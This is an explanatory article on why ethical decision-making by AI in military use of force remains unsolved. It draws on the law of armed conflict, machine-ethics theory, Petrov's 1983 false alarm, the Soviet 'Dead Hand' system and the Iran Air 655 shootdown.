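# Why an AI system acting ethically in life-or-death military decisions is considered an unsolved problem

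## What acting ethically requires when force is used

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to attack them. Whether any machine can act ethically in that role is an open question in engineering, law and moral philosophy, and it is hardest where time is short. When a radar or satellite detects something approaching, the system has seconds or minutes to respond, using data that are incomplete and may be wrong. If it mistakes an airliner for an attacking aircraft and fires, it kills everyone aboard. In a nuclear warning centre, like the one where the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted an alert in 1983, a wrong answer could start a war. Waiting is also dangerous because the threat may be real.

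A good officer deciding whether to use force draws on legal training, orders, experience of how equipment fails, and a sense of what would be wrong. Anyone who wants a machine to do the same first has to spell out what each of these contributes.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does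 not need to contain AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do some modes of the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. With all of these weapons, the user does not choose the specific person or object that triggers the strike and is unlikely to know exactly when it will happen.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to the person who makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, when they identify, select and strike targets. Decision-support systems can help compile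 the target list beforehand, track a chosen target during the mission, and estimate the damage afterwards, but they do not carry out the attack.

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it strikes unless something prevents it, whereas if decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person has to accept it first. How much protection this gives depends on the person. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss evidence against it, weakens that protection. These two kinds of system also overlap in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to fire with the operator in manual mode but engages the target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Who decides therefore depends on how the crew has set up the equipment, not just on its type.

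### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main legal rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross also lists the core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

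Distinction is the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict "shall at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants". Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is in civilian use. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on facts that no sensor registers. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he does it for personal gain, but is a lawful target during the theft if he does it to help the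 enemy.

Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The wording is in Articles 51 and 57. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander can comply and still cause a disaster, or break the rule and by luck hurt no one. Suppose blowing up an ammunition lorry beside a block of flats would probably kill a family. If the lorry is one of hundreds, most people would call the harm excessive, but if it carries the rockets for an attack due within the hour, many would hesitate to say so. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

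Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot about to bomb a bridge who sees a bus full of children drive onto it has to reconsider, even though the attack was lawful a minute earlier.

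Autonomous weapons make the timing of these duties difficult. The ICRC stressed in a submission to the United Nations that the law binds the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself. But once the weapon is active, its users no longer choose the target or the time of the strike. The ICRC concludes that they must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its use, and that they can do this only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. The duty to call off an attack is even harder to meet, because if nobody is watching when a bus drives onto a targeted bridge, nobody will know to stop the strike.

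### When law, orders and morality disagree

Military forces also act under rules of engagement, which are orders that specify when they may use force. These rules are often more restrictive than the law. A government may want to avoid escalation or keep a population's goodwill, and so forbid shots that the law would allow. What one morally ought to do can differ from both the law and the rules of engagement.

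Soldiers can obey the law and their orders and still act unethically. For example, a patrol might see an armed enemy soldier in uniform walking towards a barn where villagers are hiding. The law permits the patrol to shoot him because he has not surrendered and is not wounded, but the patrol's rules of engagement allow fire only in reply to fire. If the patrol has good reason to believe that he means to kill the villagers, many people would say that it ought to shoot. In a second case, the soldier is walking home ten minutes before a ceasefire, and both the law and the patrol's orders permit fire. Shooting him would still be a pointless killing.

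A machine that followed the law without error would therefore meet only part of what acting ethically requires. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that many ethical considerations about AI-driven weapons lie outside codified international law. The law is easier to program than these considerations because it is written down, but a system built only to follow the law will fire in some cases where a decent soldier would not.

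### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to make machines choose actions by moral standards. Much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor's paper *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have made it safe, as with autopilots and cash machines. A cash machine hands over the right sum because of how engineers built it, and it contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent works directly with ethical principles or information, applies them to varied situations, and resolves conflicts between principles reasonably. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents. He set aside "full" ethical agents, which would have consciousness, intentionality and free will as adult humans do, because such machines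 might never exist.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use their current autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. To the extent that these weapons are acceptable, they are acceptable as implicit ethical agents, because people made the moral decisions in advance by choosing where to put the weapon and what it may hit. The ICRC also reports that armed forces are loosening these limits and widening the range of targets. The more they do so, the more often a weapon will encounter situations that nobody decided on beforehand, in which it would have to be an explicit agent to behave well.

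There are two main ways to build one. The top-down approach is to write explicit moral or legal rules into a machine, which checks each possible action against them. An inspector can read the rules. Ronald Arkin's design for a weapon controller programmed with the laws of war is a military example. But a short rule can have consequences its author never intended. Moor illustrates this with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, he points out, the law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to obstruct their owners' plans because most plans involve some risk. The underlying issue, called codifiability, is whether correct moral judgement can be stated in full as rules that can be applied without further judgement. Article 51 does require further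 judgement, because whoever applies it has to decide in each case what counts as "excessive".

The bottom-up approach has a machine learn moral judgement from examples or feedback. Moor mentions training a neural network and evolving a program with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the versions that perform best. The obvious candidates today are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to continue and answer it, then adjusted by further training. Such a system can learn a pattern from people's judgements, so nobody has to define "excessive" for it. It can also learn their errors, and a pattern that fits the training examples may fail in a battle that resembles none of them. The system is also much harder to inspect than a list of rules. The ICRC sees this as a legal problem, because it considers using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand,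 predict or explain tantamount to firing blind.

Moor proposed treating whether either approach had worked as an empirical question, to be answered area by area. Evaluators could compare the machine's decisions with those of people or, better in his view, ask it for justifications and judge whether they are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. That was a demanding test in 2009. Language models now write fluent justifications on request, so a persuasive one is weaker evidence than it used to be that the decision behind it was sound.

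### Six requirements

We can use the law and these design problems to list what a solution would need. No treaty or official body has issued this list. It is a way to compare cases, and someone else might divide the requirements differently.

1. A stated standard. Someone has to specify what counts as acting rightly, including what to do when law, orders and morality diverge. This is separate from everything below because a machine with perfect information still needs a criterion for using it. Even the law leaves gaps: the ICRC notes that France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate.

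2. Recognition of the facts. The system has to establish who and what is in front of it. A flawless rule against shooting people who surrender does no good if the system misses the surrender, and to a sensor a soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it.

3. Sound weighing. The system has to balance the considerations as a competent and decent person would. Two officers can agree on the rule and on every fact about the ammunition lorry and still disagree about the family in the flats, so neither the rule nor the facts can do this work.

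4. Timeliness. The answer has to come while it can still change what happens. A method that reaches the right verdict an hour after the missile lands meets the first three requirements and is useless. Time also trades against them, since both checking and weighing improve when there is more of it.

5. Proof in advance. Before deployment, people need good grounds for expecting the system to behave well in conditions it has not yet met. Good behaviour so far does not supply them, because the past cases may have been easy. The law contains a version of this demand: under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

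6. Someone answerable. When the system kills wrongly, a person or institution must be in a position to explain, to accept blame and to make amends. Reliability does not remove the need, since a very reliable system will still sometimes fail. Zampaglione and colleagues warn of an "accountability gap" when AI takes part in value judgements. Moor's suggestion that engineers could repair or reprogram a faulty robot deals with the next incident. It gives the relatives of the dead no one to hold to account.

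People do not meet all six either. Soldiers misread facts, weigh considerations badly when frightened, and reach the right answer too late, and nobody can prove beforehand how a given officer will behave. Moor rightly notes that robots, like people, need not be perfect to be competent. The test should therefore include a comparison with people that covers more than accuracy. Armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, and courts can try a soldier. A machine with the same error rate might fail in unfamiliar ways and repeat the same mistake in every copy.

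### Two meanings of "unsolved"

People who call the problem unsolved may mean that no one has yet built a system that meets such requirements, or that no one could. Moor held the first view and expected that robots might someday decide well in limited situations. The ICRC comes close to the second view where the targets are people, because it holds that the necessary legal judgements "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, takes the more radical position that machines which fall short of full ethical agency are not agents at all.

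The claim that no one has built such a system needs different evidence from the claim that no one could. Testing the first means examining existing systems and the proof their makers offer. The second needs an argument about the nature of moral judgement, because failed attempts, however many, cannot show that success is impossible. A single system that met every requirement would refute that argument.

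The difficulty also depends on the target. The ICRC accepts that a weapon set to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. A weapon set to recognise the utility trucks that carry enemy soldiers could just as well hit trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would accept autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, under further limits, and wants a treaty to ban those that target people. States have so far agreed only to continue their talks through 2028, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The argument that a weapon cannot act ethically is therefore weakest when the target is a submarine in open water and strongest when it is a person whose intentions the weapon would have to infer from their movements.

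## The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the report was false, and he was right. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this the most famous near-accident involving automation, and it is the usual example of a person who judged better than a machine. Most of the evidence comes from interviews Petrov gave many years later, which are inconsistent on some of the points that matter most here.

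### The night of 26 September

Soviet ground radars could detect incoming warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide how to respond. To extend this to about 30 minutes, the Soviet Union built Oko ("Eye"), a set of satellites that watched the American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes nine satellites in long elliptical orbits, taking turns on watch. They viewed the fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background sunlight. The system had entered service only in 1983. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, 2020) cites a retired Russian general, Vasily Lata, who said that it was still in trial operation and that the officers had no experience with it.

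Petrov was a 44-year-old engineer. According to *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), he had helped design and install the command centre, a bunker south of Moscow called Serpukhov-15. He had also written its emergency protocol, he said in a 2004 interview published in the Sun Journal, and he had 80 technicians and 40 officers under him that night. Accounts differ on what his job was. Forden and his co-authors write that his centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning centre. PIR Center maintains that analysis was not his job, and that the duty officer had to pass on the alarm for the main centre to check against other sensors.

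The siren went off and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". David Hoffman, a *Washington Post* journalist who interviewed Petrov, reconstructed the events in his book *The Dead Hand*. In Korducki's retelling, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), the system rated the launch as "high reliability". Petrov told Shuster that the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". Within minutes the system reported four more launches, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack.

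Petrov then telephoned his superiors and said that the alarm was false. By his own account to the Russian agency TASS, he did this after two minutes, while Hoffman puts it at slightly under five. Some versions leave out the call. In GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he records a malfunction instead of notifying the chain of command, and Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". However, Hoffman also reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the General Staff. If so, Petrov's superiors knew about the alarm whatever he did, and he could only tell them whether to believe it.

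No missiles arrived. An investigation, which Shuster says took six months, traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. In a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, which they call a guess, the sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana lined up near the autumn equinox. High clouds then reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor one after another, and the computer counted each reflection as a launch. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but in this alignment it let sunlight in. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this rare alignment may have been the first since the system became operational, in which case no earlier trial could have revealed the fault.

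The authorities reprimanded Petrov for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm. He told the 2004 interviewer that he couldn't because he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would otherwise have to admit that the state had rushed faulty equipment into service.

### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov gave four grounds for his decision, which differ a good deal in strength.

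- Five missiles made no sense as a first strike. His training had taught him that an American attack would come with hundreds, since anything smaller would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in reply.
- The system was new, and he knew that it had flaws.
- Ground radar showed nothing. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, an Associated Press interview from 2015, adds that he thought the radar more reliable than the satellites.
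- He had what he called "a funny feeling in my gut".

According to the same interview, the radar could detect missiles only well after launch, and Petrov made his decision within five minutes. At that point the screens would have been just as empty in a real attack, so they became evidence of a false alarm only later, while he was waiting to see whether he had been wrong.

All four grounds concern the factual question of whether missiles were on their way. Petrov's interviews conflict on whether he also thought about the consequences. He told GBH's interviewer in 2016 that he had said to himself "I won't be the cause of World War III", and he told Shuster something similar in 2015. But in his 2015 Associated Press interview he attributed such lines to the makers of a film about him. He said he had no time to wonder whether he would start a world war because he had to decide how far to trust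 the computer. PIR Center treats the changes in his story as a sign of embellishment. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, who helped Hoffman with his research, sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the events. Petrov could easily have been truthful about the alarm but unsure, thirty years later, what he had been thinking during it.

The two versions involve different abilities. A better warning system could in principle do what Petrov did if he only assessed the data, but if he refused to risk causing a nuclear war, he made a moral choice that better data could not have replaced.

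### The probability of an attack

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the number of missiles mattered. It needs three inputs: how likely an attack was before the alarm, how likely such an alarm was without an attack, and how likely such an alarm was in a real attack. The values below are invented, since nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and that on a night without an attack the system raises a false alert of this kind with probability 0.001. Suppose also that a real attack would look like this with probability 0.5. The probability that an attack is under way, given the alert, is then

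(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. Even a system that is wrong on only one night in a thousand will be wrong in most of its alarms if attacks are much rarer than that.

Now suppose that an American first strike would almost never consist of five missiles, so that a real attack would look like this with a probability of only 0.01. The probability that the attack is real then falls to about 0.1%. Since the satellite is the same in both calculations, the fifty-fold drop comes entirely from knowledge of how wars start, which Petrov had and the alarm system did not. The "high reliability" rating on the panel could not replace that knowledge, because it measured how closely a flash resembled rocket exhaust, not whether anyone would start a war with five missiles.

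Another of Petrov's grounds, the newness of the system, raises the chance of a false alert. If that chance is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the original 5% probability of a real attack falls to about 0.5%, even without considering the number of missiles. The thirty computer checks add almost no evidence of an attack if they all examined the same light from the same satellite, because each would have repeated the same mistake.

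The starting probability is the hardest input to estimate. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and some Soviet leaders expected an American attack. Someone who shared that fear might have started from 1 in 100.

| Invented chance of attack that night | Real attack looks like this: 0.5 | Real attack looks like this: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
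| 1 in 10,000 | about 5% | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | about 83% | about 9% |

Two officers looking at identical screens could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both did the arithmetic correctly. Petrov's own estimate was "only 50/50", far above the figures in the top row. He may have thought war was quite likely that autumn, or he may have used the phrase as people often do, to mean that he did not know.

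### The cost of being wrong

What Petrov should have reported depended on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probability of an attack. He could confirm a false alarm, which might help start a nuclear war, or dismiss a real attack, which might delay or weaken the Soviet response. If he thought the two mistakes equally bad, he should have confirmed the attack at any probability above 50%. If he thought confirming a false alarm was 20 times worse, he should have confirmed only above about 95%. An officer who thought missing an attack was 100 times worse should have confirmed at anything above about 1%. Given the 5% estimate, that officer would have reported an attack while believing there probably was none.

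That ratio is a moral judgement. One can argue for a high threshold because dismissing a real attack would not have made the missiles more destructive. It would mainly have weakened Soviet retaliation, which would itself have killed millions of people. A Soviet general could have answered that the certainty of retaliation was what deterred the United States from launching. Whoever programs a machine for Petrov's post has to choose between these positions in advance and express the choice as a number.

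According to the 2004 interview, Petrov reported a false alarm by telephone in a firm voice, although he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. A well-designed warning system would presumably have reported its uncertainty, and such honesty is normally a virtue. But giving frightened leaders a figure of "50%" with minutes to act might have been more dangerous than Petrov's overstatement. The popular story leaves out the ethical question of whether he was right to sound surer than he was.

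### Could a machine have known better?

A programmer could have written Petrov's strongest argument as a one-line rule to treat an alert as false if it shows only a few missiles. That rule is easy to write now that the cause of the false alarm is known. In 1982, someone would have had to think of it among thousands of other possible rules, without knowing which would matter. Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in novel ones, because they can only follow the rules they have.

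The rule is also dangerous because an enemy who learned of it could open a war with five missiles aimed at Moscow and the command bunkers, and the software would dismiss them. Keeping the rule secret would help only until it leaked. The software would also dismiss a rogue or accidental launch if it involved only a few missiles. A deliberate small attack could also have fooled Petrov, but an opponent could not have read his reasoning in a program or counted on the next officer to share it.

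Instead of a fixed rule, the designers could have given the machine broader political knowledge. The Soviet Union built a program for part of this task. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a system that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression, and its biased output contributed to the war scare of that autumn. In the example above, VRYAN would have raised the starting probability towards the row of the table in which the alarm looks believable. A computer with knowledge of how wars start could therefore have been worse than one with none, if that knowledge came from people who expected an attack.

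Large language models have removed part of this obstacle. Their training text includes accounts of Petrov, and they can readily produce the argument about five missiles. It is still unclear how much weight a model would give that argument in an alarm unlike any it had read about, and researchers have so far tested such models only in simulated crises. There is no set of real nuclear attacks to train or test a model on, so it is especially hard to prove in advance that it would respond correctly.

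### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Petrov's best argument for doubting the 1983 alarm was that it showed too few missiles for a first strike. That argument would not have caught the false alarm that the American system produced four years earlier. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that on 9 November 1979, American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike and strapped themselves into their combat chairs. The warning showed 2,200 missiles, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). A first strike was expected to look like this. A computer with the rule "few missiles means false alarm" would not have flagged the warning as false, and an officer who relied only on Petrov's argument about numbers would have had cause to believe it.

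The United States had begun to prepare its bombers for take-off when checks against radar and satellite reports showed that the warning was false. The fault was in the computers that processed and displayed the warnings, so the sensors were still giving correct readings. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip again put Soviet missiles on American screens, and again the sensors had detected none.

Independent sensors help because they rarely make mistakes at the same time. If two systems each raise a false alert on one night in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same night about once in a million. With the invented figures from before, and a 0.5 chance that both would report a real attack in this form, an alert from both would mean about a 98% probability of an attack, compared with 5% for an alert from one system considered by itself. This calculation does not hold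 if the errors share a cause.

The 1983 error arose inside the sensor, and the radar could not yet have contradicted it, so Petrov had no independent check in time. The Soviet Union apparently concluded that it needed one. Forden and colleagues report that from 1984 it seems to have kept a satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic to keep the American missile fields constantly in view from a second angle, free of reflections. It also changed the hardware and software to filter out such events.

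The strongest part of the case for machines is that a computer can follow a rule such as "wait until a different kind of sensor confirms the attack" without any moral insight, and this rule would have identified all of these alarms as false. However, waiting for the radar would have used up about half of the 30 minutes of warning that Oko was built to provide, and a state that believes it must launch its missiles before they are destroyed cannot easily wait that long.

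People sometimes also used context that radar doesn't measure. Sweeney describes an alarm in October 1960, when radar in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack that turned out to be the rising moon. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was visiting New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States hard to believe.

### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, as the popular version claims he did. He had no authority to launch anything, and Podvig, writing for his research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), doubts that a launch was close. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, up to the General Staff. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, so it did not plan to fire on a warning alone. Podvig thinks its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command that made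 the forces ready to retaliate, with no launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, likewise told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation.

Other specialists disagree. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders who heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's argument is based on how the Soviet system was designed to work, and Blair's on how leaders might behave under extreme pressure. The design is much better documented, which favours Podvig, but nobody has observed a government in that position. Podvig concedes that no one knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He still praises Petrov, because it took courage to contradict a computerised assessment that its designers were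 proud of, and because Petrov did not know what his superiors would do either.

Even if Petrov did prevent a war, that would not prove that a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each use of force, makes such systems safe. We cannot infer from one correct override how often overrides are correct. The history of nuclear alarms is especially unhelpful because every alarm so far has been false. A device that printed "false alarm" whatever the sensors reported would have a perfect record to date and would be worthless. Similarly, we could not use an officer's record alone to tell whether he had excellent judgement or never believed any alarm.

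Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". If he was right, the rule that a human must assess the alarm would have failed on most other nights. Horowitz and colleagues connect this with automation bias. In flight simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems that it did not flag, and followed it even when their training suggested danger. A siren and a flashing red panel may well strengthen this bias.

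Distrust of machines can be just as mistaken. Horowitz and colleagues also cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people still preferred human forecasters after watching an algorithm outperform them. Petrov's suspicion of a new system was sound, but the same suspicion would have led him to dismiss a true warning. People have also made the opposite, fatal error of treating harmless aircraft as threats, as when an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft.

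### Why a state might automate retaliation

Although machines can cause false alarms, the Soviet Union came close to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. It developed a semi-automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Accounts of how it worked differ. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A person therefore still made the final decision, but the machine had already assessed the situation for him.

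Horowitz and colleagues expect such systems to appeal most to states that fear losing their ability to strike back. Nuclear weapons must always be ready to fire on command but must never fire by accident or without authority, which the political scientist Scott Sagan calls the always-never dilemma. The more insecure a state feels, the more it will prioritise being ready to fire. Automation can encourage caution up to a point, since leaders who are sure that retaliation will happen without them have less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. But this requires a system that is nearly immune to false alarms. Perimeter was designed to detect explosions instead of launches, so sunlight on clouds would not have met its conditions.

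Schwartz and Horowitz examine another motive, which is to make threats believable. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. They compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands control of the launch to a computer does something similar, because the computer will not take the consequences of firing into account unless someone has programmed it to.

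They tested this in preregistered survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, then read a randomly assigned Russian threat meant to deter NATO countries from giving Estonia certain kinds of military help. One threat was ambiguous and did not mention nuclear use. The others were explicit threats of a nuclear launch, carried out by either people or an automated system. Respondents judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO gave the help anyway, and whether they themselves would give in to the threat.

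Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones, with or without automation. All three samples showed at least some evidence that automated explicit threats were more credible or more effective than non-automated ones, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public, but not the parliamentarians, also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated one made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to disarm, so a state that used it might face a stronger opponent later.

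These answers concern an imaginary crisis, and a government in a real one might respond quite differently. The experiments also measured only how the threatened side reacts, not whether any leader would accept the risk of giving up control. Still, the motive they describe conflicts directly with machine ethics. An automated threat works because the opponent believes the system will not hold back, so a machine able to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did, would be less frightening. Some nuclear-armed states have since pledged to keep people in control of launch decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation either, but they advise governments to prepare for adversaries who may decide it is worth the danger.

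## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns: human judgement in minutes

Petrov correctly distrusted a false alarm, but two later cases ended in deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers showed it climbing, as an airliner would. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews relied on Patriot missile systems that had misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, and shot the aircraft down. Official inquiries later established what the crews knew and how long they had to think.

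### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The fullest account of the first case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded on tape what the radar measured and what most of the operators did at their consoles, so Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with the data.

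On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser was pursuing Iranian gunboats after one of them had fired at or near its helicopter. The cruiser opened fire on the boats at 9:43 local time. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Its assigned air corridor passed over the battle.

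The radar picked up the aircraft almost at once but could not show its size. A sailor checked the timetable but did not find the flight, which was 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official US Navy history, also blames the dim light in the control room and a time-zone difference for the oversight. At 9:50 an operator reported a military transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. (A transponder is a radio device that replies to queries with an identifying code.) The airliner was sending only a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that the operator's equipment had still been querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had left it, and that a parked military aircraft could have replied. After the operator's report, a colleague labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens that the captain, William Rogers, used.

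Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) unless the aircraft turned away. When the aircraft reached that distance, he waited, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. The table lists the altitudes recorded on the tapes alongside events in the control room.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
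| 9:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Officers have airline timetables to hand |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge |
| 9:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin shortly afterwards |
| 9:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles, and several men later recall an altitude of 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

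The missiles hit at 13,500 feet and killed everyone aboard. The airliner had climbed all the way.

The ship had sent repeated radio warnings, and nobody had answered. That silence was weak evidence of an attack, because a harmless airliner would have been about as silent as a fighter. Many of the warnings went out on a military frequency, some of them addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and with two control centres.

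### Why the crew reported a descent

Whether the aircraft was rising or falling mattered because an attacker would be more likely to descend towards the ship. The sailor coordinating tactical information reported that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire.

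Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how men could have reported the opposite of what their consoles displayed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The U.S. Department of Defense report lists this explanation among its opinions and says only that such distortion "may have played a major role", but later writers often cite it as the inquiry's finding.

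The same report raises a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners took it for the altitude. Several men also recalled a height of 7,800 feet. The aircraft did pass through that height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Some of the crew may have remembered a real reading and attached it to the wrong moment.

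Cox gives a different explanation. The airliner's track number was first 4474 and then changed to 4131. The computer gave the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got described the jet. Fogarty had ruled out such a mix-up because no two aircraft had carried the new number at the same time, but this does not rule out a question that used the old number. Fogarty's own timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 at 9:52 and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots. That is close to the speed some of the crew remembered for the airliner, which was flying at about 385 knots.

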